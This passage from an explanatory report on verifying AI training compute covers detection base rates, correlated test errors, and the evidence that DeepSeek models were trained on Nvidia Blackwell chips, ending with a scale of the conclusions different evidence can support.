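Sources that need little access can help find candidate sites but reveal little about what those sites compute, and identifying training usually requires equipment or software on the site. For the example cluster, an investigator might start with a record of an order for 8,192 accelerators, use permits to find the building, check its cooling on satellite images, and only then ask for a power meter or flow records. Starting with the images would be less promising because the cluster is slightly smaller than the sites Clymer's classifier is known to detect.

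### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when hidden runs are rare. Suppose that 5 of 1,325 large data centres hide a training run. A verifier tests each site once, with a 96% chance of detecting a run and a 1% chance of flagging an innocent site:

5 × 0.96 = 4.8 correct flags,

1,320 × 0.01 = 13.2 false flags.

The test flags about 18 sites, and only about 5 of them have a hidden run, so the chance that a given flag is right is 4.8/18, or 27%.

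The same calculation in terms of odds makes it easier to add more evidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × detection rate / false-alarm rate.

The odds start at 5 to 1,320. A flag multiplies them by 96, which gives about 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 27%. The starting odds matter as much as the quality of the test. If there were only 335 large data centres, the low end of Pilz and Heim's range, a flag would be correct 59% of the time. If the verifier had to test 30,000 smaller sites for the same five runs, a flag would be correct less than 2% of the time.

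The number of false flags also depends on the number of tests. The power meter's 1% false-alarm rate applies to one five-minute recording, and a day contains 288 of them. Testing every recording separately would produce about 3,800 false flags a day across the 1,320 innocent sites, so Kimpson's group uses a different rule for whole days. With that rule's false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the 87% detection rate under the strongest concealment, about three in four flags would be correct.

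### A second test and shared errors

A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to the first test's. Suppose the verifier runs a second test, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, on the 18 flagged sites. It should flag 4.6 of the 4.8 real cases but only 0.13 of the 13.2 false alarms. A site flagged by both tests would have a 97% chance of hiding a run.

But two tests can give false alarms for the same reason. A weather simulation that alternates between computing and exchanging data could set off alarms on both power use and internal traffic. The table shows what happens if some of the first test's false alarms have a cause that always triggers the second test too.

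| False alarms with a shared cause | False flags after both tests | Correct flags after both tests | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 4.6 | 97% |
| 10% | 1.4 | 4.6 | 76% |
| 50% | 6.7 | 4.6 | 41% |
| All | 13.2 | 4.6 | 26% |

In the last row, the second test is slightly worse than useless, because it removes a few real cases and no false ones.

Missed detections can also share a cause. If two tests each miss 4% of runs independently, only 0.16% of runs escape both. But a run whose accelerators rarely synchronise may have neither a clear rhythm in its power use nor regular bursts of gradient traffic. An operator trying to hide a run will also look for methods that work against several tests at once.

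The best second test relies on different evidence from the first. After a power meter raises an alarm, a telemetry classifier is not a fully independent check because it also measures power. Recomputing a randomly chosen piece of the site's declared work would be more independent. A software bug can make the recomputation fail, but there is no particular reason to expect such bugs more often at sites with a rhythmic load.

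### DeepSeek and the chips in Inner Mongolia

Press claims need the same care. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules barred from export to China. Bloomberg's summary of the report, *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), said smugglers had allegedly installed the chips in data centres in other countries, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China.

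PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) put the number of chips at 2,000 to 2,300. It also quoted Nvidia as saying it had seen nothing to substantiate such a smuggling scheme, which it called far-fetched. According to PhoneArena, DeepSeek denied using Blackwell chips and said it was training the model on older Nvidia H800s and Huawei chips.

In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to a Reuters report carried by Telegraph India (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official, who was not named, declined to say how the government knew. The official's claim and The Information's report may have the same original source, so they shouldn't count as two independent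 pieces of evidence.

Technical evidence about the chips followed in November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the published parameters of six Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. The accelerator divides this work among its processing units, so the number of units affects where each random number ends up. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 it fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

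Training changes most of these numbers, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for a match, then ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's parameters, and an older H100 reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. A search that large will produce some accidental matches, but DePue calculated that even the weakest of his six main results was far stronger than chance would explain.

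An AMD chip with some of its units switched off can produce the same layout. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but DePue hasn't named the researchers. By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

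The result identifies the chips that created the starting values, but DeepSeek could have moved the model to other hardware afterwards. DePue's report still treats the match as evidence that the model was also trained on Blackwell chips. The method can't show where the chips were, and the report, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), acknowledges that the findings don't establish location, means of access or any export violation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives a possible innocent explanation, that the companies rented chips abroad, which was apparently legal at the time. The US rule on remote access took effect five days after that article.

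| Claim | Source | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips created V4-Flash's starting values | DePue | Public model files, code and tests on physical chips |
| DeepSeek trained its new model on Blackwell chips | US official, The Information | None from either; DePue's result gives indirect support |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | US official | None |
| Smugglers brought the chips to China | The Information | None; unnamed sources |
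| DeepSeek used only H800s and Huawei chips | DeepSeek | None; DePue's result counts against it |

The official didn't name the model. V4 is the likely candidate, but DePue's result doesn't confirm that the official meant V4. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on DeepSeek's denial. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. That makes the Huawei part of the denial less likely to be true, but DeepSeek could be an exception.

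Satellite images might not help much with the location. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, plus the 74% Epoch AI adds for other equipment, 2,300 Blackwell chips would draw about 4 megawatts. That is less than half the size at which Clymer's classifier is known to work. A larger building would be easier to find, but an image couldn't show which chips were inside. Signed location replies could show where the chips are now, if DeepSeek agreed to provide them, but not where they were during training.

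### A scale of conclusions

A stronger conclusion needs evidence for more of the links between the building, the chips, the computation and the finished model. The scale below lists conclusions from weakest to strongest.

| Conclusion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| This site could hold a large cluster | Images or permits that show enough power and cooling |
| It holds about this many AI accelerators | Purchase records, an inspection or signed replies from the chips, consistent with the site's power |
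| It is probably training a model | Internal traffic or a power rhythm typical of training, measured on equipment the operator can't alter, and a second test with different causes of error |
| It trained a model of about this size | Flow records for the whole run, plus the number and speed of the accelerators and the training method |
| It trained this named model | The evidence for the run's size, plus saved states of the model that recomputation links to both the site's recorded traffic and the finished parameters |
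| It ran no undeclared training | Taps on every connection, and declared work that accounts for nearly all the accelerators' time |
| The country ran no undeclared training | The same at every known site, plus an account of nearly all the country's chips |

The public evidence for the Inner Mongolia claim doesn't support even the weakest of these conclusions, because nobody has publicly identified the building. DePue's result is strong evidence about a type of chip, but it doesn't belong on this scale because it isn't about a site. The US government may have better evidence that it can't publish without exposing its source. Unless it publishes that evidence, an outside analyst can report that an official made the claim, but can't treat the location as established.
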